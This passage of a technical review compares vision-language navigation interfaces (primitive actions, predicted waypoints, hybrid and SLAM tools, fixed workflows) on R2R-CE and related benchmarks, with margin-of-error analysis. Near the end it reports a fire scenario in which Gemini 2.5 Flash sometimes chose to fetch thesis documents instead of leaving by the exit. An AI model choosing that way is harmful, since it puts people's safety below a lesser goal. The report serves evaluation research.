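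The map includes only places the cameras have seen, and the distance rules exclude some of those as waypoints. In an empty hall 6 m wide, the software never offers a waypoint in the middle 2 m, because that strip is more than 2 m from either wall. In a doorway 0.8 m wide, only the middle 0.2 m is far enough from both sides of the frame, and points about 1 m apart can easily miss it. The model can often get through anyway by choosing a waypoint in the room beyond.

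Stairs need an exception, because steps would otherwise look like obstacles. The software accepts any point that touches a surface it has identified as stairs, so an object it mistakes for stairs would count as walkable. It keeps a separate map for each floor and switches maps when the agent reaches a level platform after climbing or descending at least three quarters of the estimated height of a storey.

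This method depends more on an accurate estimate of the agent's position than pixel pointing does. If the estimate drifts, new points land in the wrong place, and a wall may appear twice or a doorway may seem closed. With pixel pointing, each move depends only on the current depth image, so an old error doesn't affect the next target. Habitat gives the software the exact position, so drift doesn't occur there.

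The model should rarely pick an unreachable waypoint, because the software removes those before drawing the marks. Li and colleagues also added a fallback for when the agent goes off course. A language model splits the directions into parts, and the agent gets a limited number of steps for each. If the agent exceeds the limit, it returns to where that part began and tries again. This happened in 18.3% of R2R-CE episodes, and 30.8% of those ended in success, so the fallback rescued at most about 6% of all episodes. But it does force the agent to turn back, which Claude Opus 5.5 rarely did in time on its failed trips.

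Even when every waypoint is reachable, the model can still choose the wrong one. On one failed trip reported by Li and colleagues, the directions specified the second door on the left. The software had marked that door with a 1, but the model chose 4, which marked a different door.

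## How much does a waypoint interface improve success?

The gain depends heavily on the model. When Zhou and colleagues replaced primitive actions with waypoints, success on R2R-CE rose from 5% to 43% for Qwen3.5-4B, a very small model, and from 46% to 67% for GPT-5.5. It hardly changed for Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, the strongest models in the comparison.

Each comparison keeps the model, the program that runs it and the 100 episodes the same. In the waypoint version, the model has one tool each for looking around, going to a numbered place and stopping.

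| Model | Primitive actions | Waypoints only | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% | +38 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7% | 44% | +37 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 41.3% | 53% | +11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 67% | +21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 51.3% | 60% | +8.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.7% | 65% | +9.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.7% | 73% | +16.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 69% | +0.7 |
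| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | −0.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | +1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | −2 |

Each waypoint score comes from a single run, except Opus 5.5's, which is an average of three. Each primitive-action score is an average of three runs, except those of the two smallest Qwen models.

With waypoints, all eight models that scored below 60% with primitive actions gained at least 8.7 points, while the other four changed by two points or less. Fable 5 and Opus 5 failed about 30% of their episodes with either interface, so a lack of room to improve doesn't explain the small changes. By comparison, waypoints removed almost two-fifths of GPT-5.5's failures.

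A model's overall strength doesn't fully predict how much it gains from waypoints either. GPT-5.5 scored 3 points below Haiku 5.5 with primitive actions but 8 points above it with waypoints.

With waypoints, GPT-5.5 completed more trips, but its successful trips were not noticeably more direct. SPL divided by SR was 0.87 with primitive actions and 0.88 with waypoints. GPT-5.6 Sol completed more trips and also took more direct routes, with the ratio rising from 0.74 to 0.88.

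### How large a difference has to be

A score on 100 episodes is an estimate of how the model would do on all routes of this kind. If its true success rate is *p* and the episodes are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / 100)

The standard error for GPT-5.5's 46% is 4.98 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 10 points either way.

The difference between two scores is less certain than either score alone, because both could be off. For GPT-5.5, the two standard errors combine to √(4.98² + 4.70²) = 6.85 points, which gives a margin of 13.4 points, well below the gain of 21. By the same calculation, the gains of the two small Qwen models and GPT-5.6 Sol also exceed their margins. The gains of Qwen3.5-Plus, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 don't exceed their margins of 13 to 14 points.

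This calculation is too strict, because both interfaces ran on the same episodes. What matters is how many episodes changed outcome. If waypoints rescue *b* episodes and spoil *c* others, the standard error of the change, in percentage points, is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / 100)

Suppose both scores come from single runs, and Haiku's 10-point gain consisted of 18 episodes that changed from failure to success and 8 that changed from success to failure. The margin would then be 9.8 points, just below the gain. If more episodes had changed outcome, the same 10-point gain would fall within the margin.

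In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran several agents on the same 188 episodes of VLNVerse, mostly two or three times each, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the episodes. Their own agent beat one rival by 9.1 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The formula for unrelated episodes would have given a margin of 9.4 points, which suggests roughly how much using the same episodes reduces the uncertainty.

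A similar reduction on R2R-CE would shrink the margins of 13 to 14 points to about 9 or 10. Qwen3.5-Plus's gain would then exceed its margin, and the gains of Haiku 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 would be borderline. However, failures cluster by building, which makes the true margins somewhat larger than these reduced figures.

Scores also vary when a model repeats the same routes. In the 14-model comparison, the standard deviation across a model's three runs was typically about 2.6 points. This variation alone gives a margin of error of about 6 points when comparing a single run with a three-run average. All eight gains among the weaker models are larger than that, so they would probably recur on these 100 routes. The smaller of these gains are less certain to recur on other routes.

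The program that runs the model also affects its score. When Zhou and colleagues ran twelve models in mini-swe-agent instead of the vendors' own programs, with the same tools and episodes, scores changed by −8 to +8 points. Differences of that size between studies are therefore weak evidence that one interface is better than another.

### What changed besides the movements

The waypoint version also returns four views per look instead of one. A model that can see a doorway behind it without turning may succeed more often however it moves. Zhou and colleagues point out that their results measure the combined effect of the waypoints and the extra views.

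The numbered circles also tell the model which parts of the floor are probably free, because the predictor places them using depth images that the model doesn't receive. The predictor was also trained on different buildings from the same collection as the test buildings. Zhou and colleagues therefore don't count the waypoint results as strictly zero-shot.

The software also turns the agent to face the chosen place exactly, without using any of its 500 actions. With primitive actions, the model can only turn in steps of 15 degrees, and each step uses one action.

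The limit on moves puts the waypoint interface at a disadvantage. The model's thirtieth waypoint move ends the episode before it can issue a stop, which counts as a failure. A typical 9 m route needs only about five moves, so the limit mainly penalises long searches.

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's 16-point gain may come from extra reasoning, because its waypoint run used medium reasoning effort while its primitive-action runs used the default, which is low. In a separate single run with primitive actions, a much higher setting raised its score from 56% to 62%.

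### Offering both, and adding a map

Zhou and colleagues also tested a hybrid version, in which the model keeps its primitive actions and can also use waypoints at any step. It can cross a hall by picking a waypoint, then use small steps to get through a doorway that the predictor missed.

They also added a map built by simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). SLAM software tracks distinctive points from one image to the next and uses their shifts to work out how the camera moved. It then updates its estimate of the camera's position and extends a map of the surroundings. Zhou and colleagues used an existing program, ORB-SLAM3, which worked from colour and depth images without exact positions from the simulator.

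The model can call tools that return its estimated position, a top-down map, the path it has walked or four views around it. Other tools put named markers on the map and preview a route to any point on the known floor. None of these tools moves the agent, so the model still has to follow the previewed route itself.

| Model | Primitive actions | Waypoints only | Hybrid | Primitive + SLAM | Hybrid + SLAM |
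|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.0% | 59% | 51% | 51% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 68.3% | 69% | 77% | not tested | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.7% | 70% | 78% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 83.7% | 85.7% | 82.7% | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 81% | 83% | 79% | 86% |

The four stronger models all did better with the hybrid version than with waypoints alone, and better still with SLAM added to it. Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the five, did best with waypoints alone, likely because the hybrid version let it fall back on small movements, which it handles badly. It made more calls per episode with the hybrid version, which is consistent with this explanation. But the 8-point difference comes from one run of each version and could be chance.

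Opus 5.5's scores are the most reliable because each is an average of three runs. Its success rate rose 5.7 points, from 82.3% to 88.0%. Variation between runs would explain only about 4 points, so the gain would probably recur on these 100 routes. It might not appear on other routes, where the margin of error is nearly 10 points by the strict formula and perhaps 6 or 7 after accounting for both scores coming from the same episodes.

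The effect of SLAM is even less certain. It improved the hybrid version for all five models, but only by 1 to 5 points. With primitive actions alone, the changes ranged from a loss of 4 points for Fable 5.1 to a gain of 5.3 for Opus 5. The SLAM tools also include the free four-view look, so even a real gain might not come from the map.

That free look allows a partial check on the problem with the camera views. With primitive actions and the SLAM tools, Haiku could get the same wide view as in the waypoint version, but it scored 51%, against 59% with waypoints. The wider view alone probably doesn't explain Haiku's gain. The check is weak because the model had to ask for the wide view and may rarely have done so. A version with primitive actions that always returned a panorama would settle the question.

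### Calls, time and cost

Waypoints make navigation more efficient even where they don't raise success. The table gives calls, time and cost per episode as percentages of the same model's figures with primitive actions.

| Model | Waypoints only: calls / time / cost | Hybrid: calls / time / cost | Hybrid + SLAM: calls / time / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43 / 42 / 55 | 58 / 58 / 78 | 67 / 93 / 105 |
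| Claude Fable 5 | 34 / 38 / 27 | 47 / 52 / 40 | 53 / 78 / 60 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 45 / 56 / 47 | 54 / 59 / 60 | 65 / 81 / 78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57 / 53 / 81 | 59 / 62 / 88 | 64 / 96 / 105 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48 / 42 / 68 | 58 / 49 / 82 | 64 / 76 / 106 |

For Opus 5.5, waypoints shorten the average episode from 34 calls to about 19 and from 108 seconds to just under a minute. The cost falls much less, from 21 to about 17 cents, probably because each look returns four views instead of one.

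The savings are far larger for Fable 5, whose cost falls from $3.43 to about 93 cents per episode. Each call it avoids saves more because it sent about 27,000 input tokens with each call, four times as many as Opus 5.5.

These savings are easier to trust than the small differences in success. Every model needed fewer calls with waypoints, and most took about half the time. For Opus 5.5, the hybrid version keeps most of the time saving and probably doesn't lower success. Adding SLAM cancels nearly all of the time saving and makes an episode slightly more expensive than with primitive actions.

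### The same models in fixed workflows

In the tests so far, the model decided when to look, when to move and when to stop. Many earlier systems instead put waypoints inside a fixed workflow. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SmartWay*, describe one that goes through the same procedure at every step:

1. A waypoint predictor proposes places to go.
2. Another network lists the objects visible in the direction of each place.
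3. The VLM receives one prompt with the directions, a record of earlier moves, its previous plan and the current options.
4. It returns an updated plan and exactly one choice. One of the options is to go back to the previous position.

SmartWay adds an option to go back and a better predictor. With GPT-4o, it succeeded in 29% of the same 100 episodes, compared with 28% with only the option to go back, 26% with only the new predictor, and 24% with neither. All four scores are well within each other's margins of error, so they are only weak evidence that either feature helped.

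Zhou and colleagues ran seven current models in two waypoint workflows, SmartWay and the newer O2C-Nav. The last column repeats the first table's waypoint results, from runs in which the model directs the process.

| Model | Primitive actions, model directs | SmartWay | O2C-Nav | Waypoints only, model directs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 40.3% | 38% | 41% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.0% | 49% | 54% | 67% |
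| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.7% | 45% | 58% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69.7% | 52% | 61% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.7% | 59% | 72% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.3% | 65% | 69% | 83.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 62% | 62% | 81% |

GPT-5.5 scored 3 points higher in SmartWay and 8 points higher in O2C-Nav than with primitive actions, but both gains are within the margin of error. Fable 5.1 scored 21 points lower in both, and Opus 5.5 scored 17 points lower in SmartWay and 13 points lower in O2C-Nav. These losses exceed even the strict margins of about 12 points, as do the losses for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in SmartWay.

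Better models improve a workflow's results, but by less than they improve results without one. SmartWay's success rate more than doubled between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5. Across the seven models, though, scores span only 27 points in SmartWay, compared with 43 points with primitive actions.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that stronger models do better when they direct the process themselves. This also seems to apply to GPT-5.5, which scored 67% when it chose waypoints in its own way (last column), 18 points more than in SmartWay and 13 more than in O2C-Nav. For the four models with results in all columns, the gap between a workflow and free use of waypoints ranges from 13 to 28 points and doesn't grow consistently with model strength.

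GPT-5.5 therefore seems to have gained only slightly in the workflows because the fixed procedure offset most of a large benefit from waypoints. For Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, waypoints brought little or no benefit to offset the loss from that procedure. This explanation is tentative because the workflows also differ from the freer version in their prompts and in how they present images and earlier moves. Each workflow score also comes from a single run, and AgenticNav's developers measured 44% for SmartWay with GPT-5.5 on the same episodes, 5 points lower than Zhou and colleagues did.

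### Why structure that helps a weak model can hold back a strong one

A waypoint predictor or a fixed workflow makes some decisions for the model. This helps when the model would have decided badly, but hurts when the predictor or workflow makes the wrong decision or leaves out the right option. Better models gain less from this, but the harm doesn't shrink because they still can't undo those mistakes.

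Li and colleagues' work with Qwen3-VL-4B shows that the benefit can be large. They found that this small model could usually tell whether a view looked like the goal, but chose where to continue a route about as well as random selection would. In their system, the model therefore rates 12 directions from 0 to 4, and software adds up the ratings on a map and picks the next move.

The software also checks the model's decisions to stop. It accepts a stop only if the average rating at the agent's current position is close to the best average so far. If the step limit approaches, the software walks the agent back to the best-rated position. Without any way of stopping, the agent passed within 3 m of the goal in 77% of episodes with detailed directions but succeeded in only 21%. The full system succeeded in 42%. Removing only the check on the model's stop decisions lowered that to 33%.

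The researchers then tried 13 ways of giving the model more responsibility, and none produced a reliable gain. In one, they doubled the limit on how long the model could reason about the route. The model then finished reasoning and answered much more often, but its answers were still close to random, and success fell by 10 points. The original limit had been cutting off many of these bad suggestions before they could affect the route. The researchers chose these settings on the same episodes they used for scoring, so the exact percentages may be somewhat optimistic.

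A rule that overrides stop decisions makes sense for a model that is within 3 m of the goal only 31% of the time when it votes to stop. Opus 5.5 stops correctly on more than 80% of its trips, so the same rule could easily reject more of its good decisions than bad ones.

Waypoints can hold a strong model back in a similar way. Li and colleagues, who developed AgenticNav, object that predicted waypoints can restrict a model to a predefined set of choices. But missing choices can't have done much harm on these 100 routes. With waypoints alone, Opus 5.5 came within 3 m of the goal in 88% of episodes, so the predictor can have kept it from getting that close in at most about 12%, and some of those failures were surely the model's own mistakes.

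Difficulty stopping in the right place may partly explain why waypoints alone didn't raise Opus 5's success rate. With waypoints alone, Opus 5 came near the goal in 81% of episodes, compared with 78% using primitive actions. But a model that can move only between proposed places can't take two small steps forward to check whether it has arrived. The hybrid version restores those steps, and Opus 5 succeeded in 78% of episodes with it. The differences are small, and Opus 5 also came near the goal more often in the hybrid version, so finer control at the end is at most part of the explanation.

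Some kinds of structure appear to help strong models as well. *NavHarness* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) kept the single camera and primitive actions but added three supporting roles. The first sets a short-term goal, such as reaching a yellow chair, and a question for checking whether the agent has reached it. The second answers that question from the new images after each round of movement. The third can summarise completed parts of the route to shorten the model's input. The model can revise a goal that no longer fits what it sees.

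Without the summaries, this raised success on the same 100 episodes from 28% to 32% for Qwen3.6-Plus, from 62.6% to 67.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 74.0% to 79.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Each gain is within the margin of error, but the strongest model gained at least as much as the weakest. Unlike SmartWay, NavHarness checks the model's progress without limiting where it can go.

The NavHarness scores also show that comparing results across studies is risky. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 28% there without the added roles, but 50% in Zhou and colleagues' test, which used the same movements and episodes. The two groups ran the model in different programs, and the 22-point difference is larger than GPT-5.5's gain from waypoints.

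## Does success through waypoints show that a model can plan?

Success through waypoints only partly shows that a model can plan. A model that succeeds this way can match directions to places, choose well among the options it gets and stop near the goal. But it doesn't have to work out where it can go, because it is given a list of options, and some interfaces also find the route for it. A low score can mislead too, because the right option may be missing from the list.

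### What the model still has to do

The table shows how three set-ups divide the work. In the last one, the model names a destination anywhere on a known map.

| Part of the task | Primitive actions | Predicted waypoints | Destination on a known map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching words to places | Model | Model | Model |
| Choosing and ordering destinations, turning back | Model | Model | Model |
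| Working out which places are reachable | Model | Predictor | Software |
| Finding a way round walls | Model | Model, one visible stretch at a time | Software |
| Judging distances and angles | Model | Software | Software |
| Avoiding obstacles, noticing blocked steps | Model | Mostly software | Software |
| Keeping its bearings | Model | Shared | Mostly software |
| Deciding when to stop | Model | Model | Model |

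The third and fourth rows matter most for this question. Planning includes working out where one can go and how to get round a wall, but a waypoint interface does some or all of that work for the model.

Waypoints also make the model's remaining work easier. Krantz and colleagues give the example of the instruction "turn left, and enter the hallway". An agent that moves in small steps has to keep turning until the hallway comes into view, without knowing how many turns that will take. With waypoints, the hallway is usually one option on the left.

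### How far an agent gets without looking

One way to find out how much the options reveal about the route is to test an agent that can't plan. Its score has to be measured, because a simple calculation can be far off. With an average of 4.1 connections per point on the Room-to-Room graph, an agent that had to guess five moves in a row would succeed about once in 1,160 attempts. But the random walker described earlier succeeds in 16.3% of episodes, because the routes are shortest paths, which rarely double back, and stopping at any point within 3 m of the goal counts as success.

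Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, retrained the original Room-to-Room network with some of its inputs blanked out. In unseen buildings, the complete network succeeded in 19.6% of episodes and a version without images in 22.1%. A third version received neither images nor directions, only its previous action and the available actions, and still succeeded in 17.1%. It could learn patterns from the training routes, such as not turning left immediately after turning right.

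The effect of images also depended on the training method. In those runs, the network always stayed on the correct route during training. When it followed its own choices during training instead, its success rate was 21.8% with images and 13.9% without. The graph therefore made it possible to do fairly well without images, but images could still improve results.

Hu, Fried and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Looking?*, repeated the experiment with two stronger networks that chose directly among connected points. They trained each network in two ways:

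| Network and training | Unseen buildings, with images | Unseen buildings, without images |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-Follower, own choices | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Speaker-Follower, correct route only | 29.0% | 35.2% |
| Self-Monitoring, own choices | 40.5% | 39.7% |
| Self-Monitoring, correct route only | 32.8% | 32.2% |

In the training buildings, images raised success in all four cases, once from 36.1% to 62.8%. There were only 61 such buildings, and the networks had apparently learned to recognize particular staircases rather than staircases in general.

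Hu and colleagues explain how a network can follow directions without images. If the instruction is to turn left at the couch and the graph allows a left turn at only one point, the agent doesn't need to find the couch. The images still contained useful information. An agent that chose each move by combining the predictions of a network with images and one without succeeded in 46.9% of episodes, compared with 43.5% when both networks had images.

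The same test gave a very different result off the graph. When Krantz and colleagues removed both colour and depth images from their simpler network, its success with small movements fell from 20% to zero. This doesn't show that a blind agent can't use directions, because the network had also lost its only way to avoid walls, which it wouldn't have needed on a graph.

*Analyzing Generalization of Vision and Language Navigation to Unseen Outdoor Areas* (2022) reports a similar case, in which agents navigated graphs of street photographs. On one dataset, an agent without images did about as well as agents with them. The interface gave every agent a code for the type of junction it was at, so the agents didn't have to identify intersections themselves. Without that code, success dropped sharply because the agents couldn't reliably recognise intersections in the photographs.

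These were small trained networks, and a current VLM can certainly recognise a couch. The results still show that a model can succeed on a graph while using almost no visual information about the building. A claim that a newer model plans from what it sees needs the same check.

### Household tasks without images

GPT-4o, a 2024 model, did about equally well on household tasks with and without camera images, completing 56.3% with them and 58.0% without. Yang and colleagues gave it 300 tasks in EB-ALFRED, the household part of EmbodiedBench, set in AI2-THOR rooms. The agent picks from a menu of 171 to 298 commands, such as "find an apple" and "pick up an apple", and the simulator carries them out, so the agent doesn't have to steer.

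On EB-Habitat, a second set of 300 tasks, the score was 59.0% with images and 56.0% without. Both differences are well within the margin of error of about 8 points. In the EmbodiedBench test with small movements, by contrast, GPT-4o scored about 40 points lower without images.

The menu helps explain this. It lists the objects in the scene and numbers those of the same kind, as in "find a cabinet_2". When a command fails, the simulator also gives a possible reason, such as that the agent is already holding something. On the 50 basic tasks, removing this feedback lowered GPT-4o's success rate by 10 points. The model also received ten worked examples, and without them its success rate fell to about 40%.

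One group of tasks identifies objects by colour or shape, which should require sight. GPT-4o did slightly better on these without images than with them, scoring 52% against 46% in EB-ALFRED and 74% against 68% in EB-Habitat. The menu may often have included only one plausible object, so the model could ignore the colour or shape.

The averages hide one large difference, on the 50 long tasks in EB-Habitat, where GPT-4o succeeded in 64% with images and only 36% without. That gap is larger than the margin of error, even for so few tasks. In EB-Habitat, the agent can travel only to pieces of furniture, so it may have to visit several before it finds an object, and it can use images to see what is at each one. In EB-ALFRED, where the agent can travel straight to any object, GPT-4o succeeded in 54% of the long tasks with or without images.

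The household tasks still test planning, since an agent that has to wash a lettuce and put it in the fridge must order its steps correctly. Yang and colleagues examined 60 of GPT-4o's failures in EB-ALFRED and attributed 55% to planning, often because a step was missing or invalid, and only 4% to perception. The scores are reasonable evidence that the model could order household steps from text, but poor evidence that it could look at a building and work out where to go.

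### Who gets the credit for a short route

Path efficiency is easy to misread when software chooses the route. In the 5-by-5 room described earlier, a wall separates the agent from the goal, and the only gap is in the top row. The shortest path is 8 m. An agent without a map might first walk 2 m down to the bottom row, find no gap, walk 2 m back and then take the correct route. It would cover 12 m and score 8/12, or 0.67, on SPL. If the agent can choose the goal on a known map, the path search finds the gap and the agent scores 1.00, even though the model may not know there is a wall.

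Predicted waypoints have a smaller effect, because the agent still has to find the gap itself. When Zhou and colleagues replaced primitive actions with waypoints, the ratio of SPL to success rate rose for eight of 12 models and fell for four. It rose by more than 0.03 only for GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.5-Plus and Claude Opus 5. Most of the rise in SPL came from additional successes rather than straighter routes.

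SPL is therefore least informative about planning when the interface includes a full map. A designer can still learn something about the model's planning by recording its choices separately from the walking. In a building with several rooms, for example, the designer could count the destinations the model visited that weren't on the way to the goal.

### When waypoints hide planning ability

A waypoint score can also understate a model's planning ability, for example when the predictor doesn't offer the stairs that the directions call for. A fixed workflow can lower the score even more, as the large losses of Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 in SmartWay and O2C-Nav suggest. Those models could clearly plan better than their workflow scores indicated.

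Stopping also causes failures when the model can't take small steps near the goal. The table, based on results from Zhou and colleagues, shows how many episodes in 100 came within 3 m of the goal but still failed.

| Model | Near misses, primitive actions | Near misses, waypoints | Average final distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.3 | 8 | 5.63 m → 5.11 m |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0 | 8 | 5.13 m → 4.30 m |
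| Claude Opus 5 | 7.6 | 11 | 4.79 m → 4.03 m |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 3.03 m → 2.28 m |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.7 | 2 | 2.70 m → 2.74 m |

For Fable 5 and Opus 5, the success rate barely changed with waypoints, but the agents finished about 0.8 m closer to the goal on average and had more near misses. Waypoints probably kept some trips from going badly wrong but made others fail at the end, and these effects could have cancelled out in the success rate. This is only a possibility, because the counts are small and most of the waypoint results come from single runs.

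### Why subtracting the scores doesn't work

The waypoint score may not be a reliable measure of planning, and the gap between it and the primitive-action score may not be a reliable measure of weak motor control. For GPT-5.5, that gap is 21 points.

This fails even in the simplest case. Suppose a model plans a route correctly with probability *p* and carries out a correct plan with probability *m*, and the two are independent. With perfect waypoints it succeeds with probability *p*, and with primitive actions *p* × *m*. The difference is

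*p* − *p* × *m* = *p* × (1 − *m*)

The drop in success from waypoints to step-by-step movement depends on planning as well as movement. If two models each carry out 80% of their correct plans when moving step by step (*m* = 0.8), but one plans correctly 90% of the time and the other 50%, the better planner loses 18 points and the weaker one 10. Judged by this drop, the better planner would appear to have worse motor control, even though both have the same *m*.

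Dividing the scores would solve this particular problem, because *p* × *m* / *p* = *m*. On the published results, it gives 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.69 for GPT-5.5, 0.83 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.98 for Opus 5.5. For Fable 5.1 it gives 1.02, which can't be a probability. The excess is within the noise, but it would also be expected if waypoints sometimes removed a good option.

In a building, planning and movement affect each other, but division still assumes they don't. An agent that picks the wrong corridor has further to walk and more furniture to avoid. One that turns too far sees different doorways and may choose the wrong one. An agent blocked by a door threshold may wrongly conclude that it misread the directions.

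ScoutNav's repair step provides some evidence that success through waypoints reflects planning ability. When Wang and colleagues removed the step, success with Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 79% to 69%. If success with Qwen3.8-27B had fallen by the same proportion, it would have dropped from 58% to about 51%, but it rose to 60%. The repair step seems to have helped the better planner more, although a 9-point difference based on single runs could easily be chance.

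Where movement can't fail, the parts of a task may be closer to independent. The 2022 outdoor study scored its agents separately on facing the right way at the start, taking the right turns and stopping in the right place. In unfamiliar areas of the Touchdown dataset, the better of its sighted agents scored 84.1%, 52.4% and 35.2% on these parts. The product of these scores is 15.5%, close to the agent's actual success rate of 14.9%. But all three parts involve planning or perception, so the result doesn't show that planning and motor control are as close to independent.

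The difference in scores between the two interfaces is most useful alongside other evidence. In one run of Claude Opus 5.5 with primitive actions, physical obstacles were the main cause of two of the 18 failures. Avoiding those two failures would have added about 2 points, and waypoints raised the model's average by 1.4 points. Both estimates suggest that problems with motor control now lower this model's score only slightly in the simulator, although neither is precise.

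### Choosing a route for a particular body

Another way to test planning is to remove movement. *CapNav* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model a video tour of a building and a list of its main places. The model has to decide whether a particular person or robot can get from one place to another, then name the places along the route or explain what blocks the way. The test covers a person without a motor disability, a wheelchair user, a humanoid robot, a four-legged robot and a sweeping robot.

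Pairing 473 journeys in 45 scanned buildings with five bodies gives 2,365 questions. The right answer can differ sharply between bodies. A four-legged robot can climb the stairs but can't operate the lift, while a wheelchair user needs the lift. The humanoid can't use stairs or passages narrower than 0.9 m, so only 22% of its journeys are possible.

The overall score averages four measures:

- whether the model judges correctly that the journey is possible
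- whether its route joins places that are actually connected
- how much of that route the body can pass
- whether it gives a correct reason when it says the journey is impossible

A random walk over the places scores 29. Four people answered 20 questions each and averaged 61, with individual scores from 49 to 75. Su and colleagues tested 13 models in November 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest with 67, followed by GPT-5 Pro with 66.

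The overall score makes weak models look somewhat better than they are. About 65% of the journeys are possible, so a program that always answered "yes" would score between 74% and 79% on the first measure, depending on how the scores are averaged across bodies. GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%. The second measure is a better test of planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a properly connected route for 73.0% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 for 49.0%. These models often couldn't name a valid sequence of rooms even though they had no steps to count and no furniture to avoid.

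Su and colleagues also inspected 1,500 answers from ten model settings. In 659, the route joined places that weren't adjacent or had the wrong start or end. In 418, the model reported an obstacle that wasn't there, and in 191 it overlooked a lack of space. Only 10 answers contradicted the description of the body, so the models made far more mistakes about the building than about what the body could do.

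CapNav doesn't isolate planning from perception. A model may connect the wrong rooms because it can't assemble a layout from separate video frames, even if it could plan well on a correct map. The model also gets a tour of the whole building in advance, so it never has to explore. The results predate every model that exceeded 80% on R2R-CE.

The test does reveal a planning problem that waypoints can hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86 for the person without a disability but 54 for the humanoid. All the models were much better at judging stairs and door sills than narrow passages or turning space. In most waypoint systems, software checks whether the next few metres are wide enough. But if the only lift is at the other end of the building, the model has to take into account early on that its body can't use the stairs. A local check will detect the problem only after the agent has gone to the wrong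 place.

Training on similar questions reduced errors and also changed the kind of errors the model made. After Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on an enlarged set, its score rose from 45.3 to 55.2, but it often judged passable gaps to be too narrow. A robot that made this mistake would avoid getting stuck and would also refuse routes it could have taken.

### Text maps and a fire

In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) also removed the camera from most of their tests. In one test, the model receives a map made of text characters that mark the start, the goal, walls and free cells. It has to draw a route on the map and list the route's coordinates. The team ran each model 100 times on each map.

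GPT-5 succeeded every time on the easy, normal and hard maps. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of its attempts on the easy map and never on the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 66%, 93% and 73%, so it did worst on the easy map. The scoring may partly explain this odd order. An answer had to reproduce the map exactly, including its spacing, and the drawing had to match the coordinates. A model could choose a valid route and still fail because it misaligned a row.

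Two more maps contained cells marked unknown. The model could assume that these cells were passable or blocked, but it had to apply its assumption consistently. On the second map, every route to the goal crossed an unknown cell, so a model that treated unknown cells as blocked had to answer that no route existed. GPT-5 succeeded in 93% of its attempts on this map and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 56%. Some of GPT-5's failures included diagonal moves, which the rules forbid.

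This is a useful test of whether a model respects a constraint when information is missing. But all 100 attempts used the same map, so they show how consistently GPT-5 solves that map, not how often it would solve a new one.

The other notable failure, which had nothing to do with geometry, came in a short text scenario about a fire. The model had to choose one of four directions, and a harder version mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in 67% of attempts, the documents in 32% and the server room in 1%. Its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and GPT-5 both chose the exit every time.

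A waypoint interface would take the robot to the documents perfectly, but better movement can't correct a bad choice of destination. A test that gives the agent a fixed goal won't reveal this kind of error. But this is a single scenario with older models, so it is weak evidence of how often a robot would make such a choice.

Han and colleagues also tested whether models could keep track of direction in text and in images. When text described a series of turns, GPT-5 named the final heading correctly in 82% to 100% of attempts. When vision-language models saw five frames from a short walk and had to name the direction of the turn, accuracy was mostly between 40% and 60%, and many models tended to answer "right" whichever way the camera had turned. A text-only planning score can therefore be much higher than the same kind of model would achieve from camera images.

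### From 7% to 86% on the same routes

Published waypoint agents have improved a lot on the 100-episode sample of R2R-CE. Wang and colleagues collected the results below. MapGPT-CE is adapted from an earlier agent built for navigation graphs.

| System | Model | Came within 3 m of the goal | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MapGPT-CE | GPT-4o | 21% | 7% |
| Open-Nav | GPT-4 | 23% | 19% |
| SmartWay | GPT-4o | 51% | 29% |
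| SmartWay | GPT-5.5 | 60% | 44% |
| AgenticNav | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 49% |
| AgenticNav | GPT-5.5 | 65% | 55% |
| AgenticNav | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 78% | 76% |
| ScoutNav | GPT-5.5 | 59% | 54% |
| ScoutNav | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86% | 79% |
| ScoutNav | GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 86% |

Better models account for much, but not all, of this rise. Changing the model raised success from 49% to 76% in AgenticNav and from 54% to 86% in ScoutNav. But with the same model, GPT-4o, success was 7% in MapGPT-CE and 29% in SmartWay. The systems also differ in their prompts, their memory and the information they take from depth images, so the 79-point rise does not measure how much planning improved.

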